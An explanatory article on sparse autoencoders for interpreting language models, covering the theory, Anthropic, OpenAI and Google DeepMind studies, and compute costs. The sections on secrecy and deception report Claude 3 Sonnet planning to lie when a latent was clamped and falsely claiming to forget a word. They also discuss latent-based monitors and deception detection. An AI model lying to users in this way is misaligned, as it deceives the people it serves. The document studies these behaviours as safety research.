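# Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Frontier Models as Compute-Heavy Interpretability

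## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why train a large one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can name. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain, by studying their internals, how neural networks produce their outputs. In 2023 Anthropic, an AI company, used an SAE to split one layer of a very small language model into about four thousand parts. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained SAEs with a million parts or more on much larger models.

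A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately using simple units called neurons. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to say what they mean.

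### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking at the text that makes each neuron fire sometimes shows what the neuron represents, but it often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

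The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a feature, a concept such as "French text" or "royalty", as a direction in the space of possible activations, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

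A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features as an equilateral triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction entry by entry and adding the results gives a reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, removes the two false readings. If the first two features are present, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the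 readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0).

This overlap is called interference, and it does little harm as long as features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a set of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks fit in more of them, such as five in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions, and language is full of rare subjects. Elhage and colleagues give the example of minor public figures, who presumably appear in fewer than one token in a million. They also say it is unclear how much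 of what they found in these toy networks carries over to real ones.

Training a model without superposition doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained such models, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. A small calculation explains why. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with a different correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two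 contexts. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and look for the feature directions afterwards.

### How the autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is the family of methods that express data as sums of a few learned directions. Even when all the directions are known, finding exactly which few produced a given activation is computationally intractable in general. An SAE computes a quick approximation instead. Bricken and colleagues preferred it to stronger algorithms partly because it scales to very large datasets, and partly because a stronger algorithm might find structure that the model itself cannot use. An SAE has much the same form as the model's own MLP layers, so its capabilities should be similar.

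Write x for an activation with n entries. The SAE has M latents, where M is its width and is usually much larger than n. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset (the bias) and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. What remains, f(x), is a list of M numbers that gives the strength of each latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus another bias. Training adjusts all the matrices and biases to make this loss small:

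L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term is a penalty S on using many latents, weighted by λ. Using more latents makes reconstruction easier but increases the penalty. The loss uses no labels or human judgement.

Anthropic's papers call the latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's first large public set of SAEs, distinguishes the two terms because a learned direction may not match a concept that the model represents.

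SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero. The 2023 version uses a ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the latent strengths. This version is easy to train, but it underestimates latent strengths. For example, if an activation lies exactly along one latent's direction at strength 3, the latent strength f that minimizes the loss (3 − f)² + λf is 3 − λ/2. The SAE can also lower the L1 penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent strength and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or by including that length in the penalty.

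Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted TopK for OpenAI's SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, and whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of active latents directly.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage with a latent whose raw signal is high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets these weak false signals through. Lowering the bias removes them but also understates every true signal. A threshold can remove them without reducing the signals above it, because it determines only whether the latent is active,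 not how strongly. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because this number changes in whole steps, it has no slope that training can use, so the Google DeepMind team estimated the slope of the average loss from values very close to the threshold.

Here is the arithmetic for a toy case. Take an activation with three entries, x = (1.6, 1.3, 1.0), and an SAE with six latents and its biases at zero. The encoder sets latent 2 to strength 2, latent 5 to strength 1 and the other four to zero. Latent 2 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and latent 5 has the direction (0, 0, 1), so the decoder returns

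x̂ = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0)

The error is (0.4, −0.3, 0), and its squared length is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.55. Adding a seventh latent with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and strength 0.5 removes the error, and the loss falls to 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. The simplest reason to want a wider dictionary is that it is more likely to contain the direction needed to reconstruct an activation. This reason is incomplete because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything.

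### Measuring an SAE

L0, one of three numbers that recur in the literature, measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case, two latents are active.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error as the SAE's average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. An SAE that reconstructs perfectly scores 0, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 1. If the average activation in the toy case were zero, the example's squared error would be 0.25 compared with 5.25 for guessing the average, or about 5%.

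The third number is the rise in language-model loss. Researchers replace the true activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This can reveal damage that FVU misses, because a small reconstruction error can fall on a direction that later layers depend on. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly similar wherever in a layer they trained an SAE, while the rise in loss was consistently larger for SAEs on the residual stream. They suspect this is because everything the earlier layers pass on has to travel through that stream.

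The raw rise in loss is hard to interpret, and a poorly chosen comparison can make an SAE look much better than it is. Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Measured against the damage from setting the activation to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. They considered that comparison too generous, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so they offered a second one. With the same SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute.

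Researchers who want to study latents without damaging the model can add the error back in. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the activation as the decoder's output plus an error term and holds the error fixed, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. But part of the computation then runs through a term that nobody has interpreted. None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand the latents, and Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

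### Probes, steering vectors and transcoders

Older tools also work with directions in activation space, and they need far less compute. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests. A researcher fits one direction w and one offset b so that the sign of w·x + b predicts the label for an activation x. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute one by taking the average activation on one set of prompts and subtracting the average on a contrasting set, for example polite and rude replies.

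Probes and steering vectors don't need a large dictionary. For an activation with 4,000 entries, a probe has 4,001 numbers to learn, while an SAE with a million latents has about eight billion. To build a probe or a steering vector, a researcher must start with a concept and examples of it. An SAE can be trained without a list of concepts, and people name its latents afterwards.

The success of probes and steering vectors, which need little compute, also supports part of the theory behind SAEs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, separates a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. The success of these tools is evidence for the weak form, but experiments have shown the strong form to be false for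 some models.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned directions. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a loss like the SAE's, which adds an L1 penalty to the squared difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. Because a transcoder replaces a step of the computation, researchers can use it to trace how concepts in one layer give rise to concepts in the next. Under the definition used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a cross-layer transcoder takes the input of one MLP and helps predict the outputs of all the MLPs after it, and researchers train the parts for all the layers together.

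### The one-layer result

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest case that still had the problem. They trained SAEs on 8 billion recorded activations, at widths from 512 to 131,072, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron tracks Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

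One author scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median score for latents was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about what they represented. The sample was small and the judge was part of the team, but tests that used a language model as the judge also favored the latents. When the SAE's output replaced the MLP's activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the MLP provides. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Apart from latents for single tokens, they could make sense of little that it found, which suggests that the latents in the real model reflect something the model had learned and not just patterns in the text.

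An SAE can find features that a probe would miss because nobody would have built a labelled dataset for them. The best example involves base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, and an SAE with 4,096 had three. Of those three, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers could not explain the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text.

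More recent work has weakened the premise that neurons are unsuitable units for interpreting a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of an 8-billion-parameter model that make a verb agree with its subject. Using a better method of measuring each neuron's contribution, they found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. This account was as compact as the one SAE latents gave, and it required no dictionary training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of the latents in use in late layers, around half in a typical case, were near copies of single neurons. In their tests, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across their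 full range. That fits the 2023 scores, which deliberately sampled the full range. Learned dictionaries kept a clear advantage on very specific concepts. When tested on particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. The case for a dictionary therefore now rests less on neurons being uninterpretable and more on the long tail of narrow concepts, which is also where dictionary width matters most.

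### The hope of a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted that long tail of features for safety research. They hoped to become confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing cannot establish this, because no one can try every input. A list of every feature in the model might help, since it would support claims about all of them and might expose "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers hoped to show that the features for deception play no part in particular computations in the model. They did not expect a model to lack the concept altogether, because any model that represents the world will represent deceit as well.

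This hope depends on the list being complete or nearly complete. A partial dictionary can show that a concept is present but not that one is absent, and it omits anything left in the reconstruction error. If a large model represents millions of concepts, many of them rare, a dictionary of a few thousand latents is too small to list them. If some concepts are not directions, as the evidence against the strong hypothesis suggests, no dictionary will be wide enough to include them all. In 2023 the argument for very large SAEs relied on large models representing millions of concepts, and it was still unsettled whether some of those concepts are not directions.

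It was also unclear whether anyone could build large SAEs. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought it plausible that training an SAE could take more compute than training the model it was meant to explain. They were still optimistic, because the big laboratories were good at scaling up. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling to the public.

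## What did the first very large sparse autoencoders find?

Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024. By May, Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team had trained three SAEs on it, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They found latents for particular people, countries and buildings, and for more abstract things such as sarcasm, flattery, secrecy and mistakes in code. They could change what Sonnet wrote by turning some of these latents up or down. The study appeared on arXiv only in May 2026, but its experiments date from 2024. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 followed about two weeks after Anthropic first published its results.

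### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic trained all three of its SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model's layers. The team chose the residual stream partly because its activations have fewer entries than those inside an MLP layer, so an SAE needs less compute. They also suspected that some features are spread across the outputs of several layers. The residual stream adds those outputs together, so an SAE there has a better chance of capturing the whole feature, unless later layers supply part of it. The team chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

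The SAEs followed the 2023 design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The training data was ordinary text, with no images and no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users, yet many latents responded to both.

### How the team tested a latent's meaning

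The latents in a trained SAE are identified only by number, so a researcher names one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked such guesses by measuring specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the latent is active, and by intervening on the latent to see whether Sonnet's behaviour changed accordingly.

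To measure specificity, the team chose four latents for their simple meanings. They took about 1,000 activations of each and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate the text around each activation from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the latent's concept had nothing to do with the passage, a 3 meant that it cleanly described the exact words on which the latent fired, and the scores between covered looser or more distant connections. The team checked some of the ratings by hand.

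A latent can also fail to activate when its concept is present. The researchers found this much harder to measure, because nobody has an unbiased way of generating text about a concept. As a basic check, they fed Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. Each time, the latent they had named after the bridge had the highest average activation of any latent.

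The intervention is called clamping. The team left the reconstruction error alone, set one latent to a chosen strength c, and let the remaining layers run on the result. If the original activation is x, the latent's natural strength is f and its direction is d, the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − f) d

In the toy case from the previous section, latent 2 had strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Clamping it to 10 adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the activation (1.6, 1.3, 1.0), which gives (6.4, 7.7, 1.0). Where the latent would otherwise be inactive, f is zero and clamping adds a fixed vector, as steering does, with the SAE supplying the direction.

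Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at every token and measured the clamped value, c, in multiples of the latent's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They usually had to exceed that maximum to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because a latent normally fires along with several related ones, while clamping changes only that latent. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever.

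### The Golden Gate Bridge

The largest SAE has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of the latent's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include mentions of other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The latent also fires on photographs of the bridge. When the team clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

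Anthropic then put the clamped model online for 24 hours as a public demonstration. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story it would write about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had changed only one latent, without instructing the model to play a part or training it further on texts about bridges.

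This is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge. The researchers had named the latent by reading text in which it fired, and turning it on in conversations where it would normally have been inactive had the effect they would have expected from the name. Anthropic also called the change precise and surgical, which is harder to accept because the model mentioned the bridge in replies to most questions, relevant or not. The researchers had set the latent to ten times the highest strength seen in training, so the result is weak evidence of what it does at ordinary strengths.

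### Errors in code

Templeton and colleagues examined the code-error latent, which comes from the smallest SAE, more carefully. They first noticed it firing on a Python function where the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero, invalid function inputs, and code that added a string to an integer. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all of them, and they suspect that other latents represent other kinds.

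Clamping the latent to three times its maximum made Sonnet predict an error message for a correct function that adds two numbers. When the latent was clamped to minus five times its maximum and Sonnet was given the misspelled version, it predicted the answer the code would have given without the mistake. When the researchers added another Python input prompt at the end of the text, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They warn that this last effect depends on small details of the prompt.

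I would not expect a latent that merely tracked the look of error messages to pass all of these tests.

### Latents at their natural strength

Ablation, which sets an active latent to zero, is a gentler intervention than clamping it to several times its maximum. The researchers used it to look for the intermediate steps of a calculation. They gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated the active latents one at a time and measured how much each ablation lowered the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are roughly the steps a person would go through. When the sentence was instead about the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers latents still mattered, but the California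 and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

A list of the most active latents would have left out most of this. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by strength across the prompt, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Ablation can find them, but it requires a separate run of the model for every active latent at every token. The team therefore also used attribution, an estimate that takes less compute. It multiplies a latent's strength by how fast the model's preference changes as the activation moves along that latent's direction. On the Bryant sentence and one other, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect of ablation, compared with 0.12 for strength alone.

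Templeton and colleagues describe the Bryant sentence as somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts, or a different wrong answer for comparison, the top latents sometimes related only to trivia questions in general or to the model's input or output words. They suspect that in some of those cases the relevant computation happens before or after the one layer they studied.

### Secrecy and deception

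The study lists many latents that might be relevant to safety, including ones for biological weapons, scam emails, power-seeking and treachery. One latent in the smallest SAE responds to secrecy and discretion, for example in passages about covert operations or giving money under a pseudonym. When this latent was clamped to five times its maximum and Sonnet had a scratchpad to reason in, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

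Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model is deceptive. A latent for deception is evidence only that the model knows about lies, not that it can lie or does lie. Clamping adds evidence that the model can lie when the researchers force the latent up. The researchers also say their work shows only that many of these latents could plausibly help with safety, not that any of them do.

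They were more interested in when such latents activate without intervention. They came closest to an answer when they asked Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but Sonnet falsely claimed that it had. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Clamping it to twice its maximum activation made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

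Nobody had been looking for an "internal conflict" latent, or for the base64 one. But the example is weak evidence that the latent can detect lies. The researchers already knew that the reply was false, and a latent for dilemmas could just as well be active when a model answers a hard question honestly. A usable detector would need measurements over many true and false replies.

The team also compared latents with steering vectors on seven concepts for which clamping had worked. They built each vector from one or two positive and negative examples, usually the same ones they had used to find the latent. The vectors worked about as well as the latents for two concepts and failed for the other five, including secrecy, flattery and code errors. This tested steering vectors at their weakest. The researchers tuned them by hand and note that with more examples the vectors might do as well as latents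 or better. They expected SAEs to be useful mainly for suggesting directions nobody had thought of.

Steering also looked less attractive once its side effects were measured. That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether turning the same model's latents up and down could reduce social biases. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarizes the result as fewer instances of bias but worse performance.

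### GPT-4

OpenAI's study focused more on how to train large SAEs and less on individual latents. Gao and colleagues trained its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens of text. Like Anthropic, they covered a single place in the residual stream, in their case five-sixths of the way through the model. They fed GPT-4 only 64 tokens at a time, which they thought might be too few to bring out its most interesting behaviour.

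Some latents in these autoencoders fire on the same concept in several languages, and others fire on technical ideas such as rings in algebra. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, shows one that responds to phrases about people or things being flawed. The clamping example comes from GPT-2 small, a much smaller and older model, where pushing a profanity latent below zero noticeably reduced swearing.

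To test the latents on more than individual examples, the OpenAI team assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best one. On GPT-4, the scores improved as the SAE trained, even though it trained without labels, and they beat the scores from single entries of the residual stream. This suggests that SAEs pick up concepts people already recognize. The measure is noisy, as the team acknowledges, and it requires researchers to assume in advance which concepts a good dictionary should contain.

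The drop in performance was equivalent to a 90% cut in GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic's figure, 65% of variance explained, measures something different, and neither figure can be converted into the other, so we can't tell from the published figures which SAE was more faithful to its model.

### Do the names fit?

Soon after the Anthropic study, AIZI (2024) objected to how it named latents in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He accepted that the Golden Gate latent represents the bridge when it is very active, but such strong activations are rare. He estimated by eye from Anthropic's plot that the name fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and that in the median case Claude 3 Opus had rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

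Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of all four test latents fit their names closely, and that the fit gets worse as the activations weaken. They suggest that a weak activation might reflect the model's lack of confidence or a looser association, such as another San Francisco landmark activating the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It might also come from interference between overlapping directions, a badly trained SAE, or a slightly wrong name. They are not very worried, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They have also seen that rounding small activations down to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

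This matters little for steering, which uses strengths at which the name fits, but it matters more for monitoring. AIZI gives the example of shutting down an AI system whenever its code-error latent fires. Because the latent also fires weakly on many things that are not errors, this would cause constant false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them would let some real errors through. A commenter on his post argued that a fair count should weight each activation by its strength. That would improve the score, but the commenter conceded that removing weak activations somewhat harms the model's predictions, so they cannot all be noise.

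OpenAI's results tend to support AIZI's side of the argument. Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones and judged that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. OpenAI also told general readers that many latents fired with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode.

Names can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit from earlier OpenAI work that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly on an automated test because it covered every case in which the unit fired, even though it also covered many in which it did not. They expect this kind of mistake to get worse in larger SAEs, whose latents are more specific. Checking for it properly with the language-model judges of the time took too much compute,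 so they used a less compute-intensive method that can describe only simple patterns of words.

Even so, when Anthropic drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, Claude 3 Opus explained the latents significantly better on average, judged by how well its explanations predicted activations it had not seen. Anthropic also looked for the neuron most closely correlated with each latent in a random sample from the smallest SAE. For 82% of the latents, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower, which Anthropic took to mean that the SAE had found something the neurons did not already show. AIZI thought 0.3 was remarkably high, since the correlations in his simulation with random numbers never reached even 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, but it means that a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in a latent's activity, so the neuron would be a poor substitute for the latent.

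Another criticism was that SAEs of different sizes seemed to find different concepts. AIZI took the 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from its smallest SAE and found counterparts for only 7 among those listed from its largest, which was 32 times as wide. This is a reason to search the large SAE for counterparts to the other 15, but it is little evidence that they are missing, because Anthropic listed only the latents its researchers happened to find. A commenter on the post was 80% confident that a proper search would turn up some of them. If most were still missing after such a search, it would be hard to trust either SAE to contain a particular concept that matters.

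### How close to the frontier was this?

People usually call a model "frontier" if it is among the most capable of its day. GPT-4 fit that description well, and Claude 3 Sonnet less well. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, placed Sonnet midway between the inexpensive Haiku and Opus, the Claude 3 model in GPT-4's class. Sonnet was still a commercial product, and vastly larger than the one-layer model of 2023. Anthropic has not published its size, but AIZI's upper estimate is that its activations had about 30,000 entries. At that size, the largest SAE had more than a thousand latents per entry, compared with the eight per neuron that Anthropic had mostly used in its 2023 work.

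Each study also covered only one layer. An SAE at a single layer can identify some of the features a model represents there but, as OpenAI acknowledged, it doesn't show how earlier layers compute those features or what later layers do with them.

The word "frontier" applies even less clearly to Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Gemma models are small, open models that anyone can download, and they were never Google's most capable systems. Gemma Scope still belongs with the Anthropic and OpenAI projects because of the effort that went into it.

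## Where do the computing power, storage and engineering go?

The main release of Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how sparse they are. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk, or about 22.5 million gigabytes. When they announced the release, they put the compute at about 15% of what Google used to train Gemma 2 9B, the nine-billion-parameter model whose activations most of the SAEs were trained on. That percentage excludes the compute used to run a larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.

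The two percentages give nearly the same number of FLOPs. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOPs per parameter per token, two for running the network forward and four for working out how to adjust its parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which gives about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²².

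### Running the model and keeping its activations

The first step is to run the language model over billions of tokens and record its activations. Gemma Scope covers three sites in each layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so a full set covers 126 sites.

Recording activations takes some engineering because a model's ordinary code discards its intermediate results. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes three options. Researchers can copy the code and add recording instructions to the copy, which then goes out of date. They can ask the code's owners to add the instructions, but the owners may need convincing. The team preferred to keep a list of small replacements and apply them when the program loads. This leaves the original code untouched, but it needs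 thorough tests because the original can change at any time. Collecting every layer's activations at once can also easily fill the chips' memory.

An activation from the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes. For the 8 billion tokens on which they trained most of their SAEs, one site therefore needs

8 × 10⁹ × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or about 100 tebibytes (TiB).

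The tokens alone would fit in about 32 gigabytes. The activations from all 126 sites take up more than 12 PiB, and those from the smaller Gemma 2 2B bring the total to about 17 PiB. The rest of the 20 PiB went to a few SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, and a reserve of spare activations.

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate them. Storage also let them retrain an SAE whenever they liked, for instance to try another sparsity level. They would have preferred to generate activations during training if disk space had been limited, their disks had been slow, or they had known all the right settings in advance.

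Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated activations during training for *Cross-Layer TopK*, a ByteDance study of cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. They needed two activations per layer for each of 3.2 billion tokens, and storing them all would have taken about 1.9 petabytes at two bytes per number. Instead, they kept a buffer of activations for 163,840 tokens, or roughly 100 gigabytes, drew random batches from it and kept refilling it. This meant they had to run Qwen again for every training run.

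### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Activations from the same document resemble one another, and an SAE that receives them in order can learn patterns that come only from the order. Researchers therefore shuffle the activations before training. Shuffling was trivial for Anthropic while the data fitted on one GPU. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes what happened when the data became too large for that.

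The team's first solution was quick to build and split the work among jobs that each read the whole dataset and wrote out a share of the shuffled result. The shuffle took hours at first and later days. By the one-layer study of 2023, the team had 100 terabytes of training data, or 100 billion activations of about one kilobyte each. If each job had written out 100 gigabytes, the shuffle would have needed a thousand jobs, which would have read 100 petabytes in total.

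In the replacement method, each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling internally, and if it doesn't fit in memory, the team runs another pass. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte. The 100-terabyte dataset therefore needs three passes, in which the jobs read about 300 terabytes in all.

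Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind shuffled activations only within groups of about a million. For Gemma 2 9B, each group takes up roughly 14 gigabytes, which fits in one machine's memory. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but they didn't check this systematically.

### Training one SAE

An SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has two matrices of 3,584 × 131,072 numbers, or about 0.94 billion parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes an estimated

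6 × 0.94 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

Running Gemma 2 9B over the same tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, at two FLOPs per parameter per token. Producing the activations for a single SAE therefore takes about three times as much compute as training it. But one run of the model produces the activations for every SAE at all 126 sites.

Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. An SAE does little arithmetic on each activation compared with a language model, so the chips must receive more than a gigabyte of activations every second. For the narrowest SAEs, loading data onto the chips took longer than the training step.

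The team let many training jobs share the same disk reads. Several servers each read one slice of a site's data and hold some batches in memory, and all the SAEs training at that site take their batches from these servers. A job that crashes or falls behind can get the batches it missed when the servers go through the data again. The SAEs at a site may therefore train on somewhat different data in a different order, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

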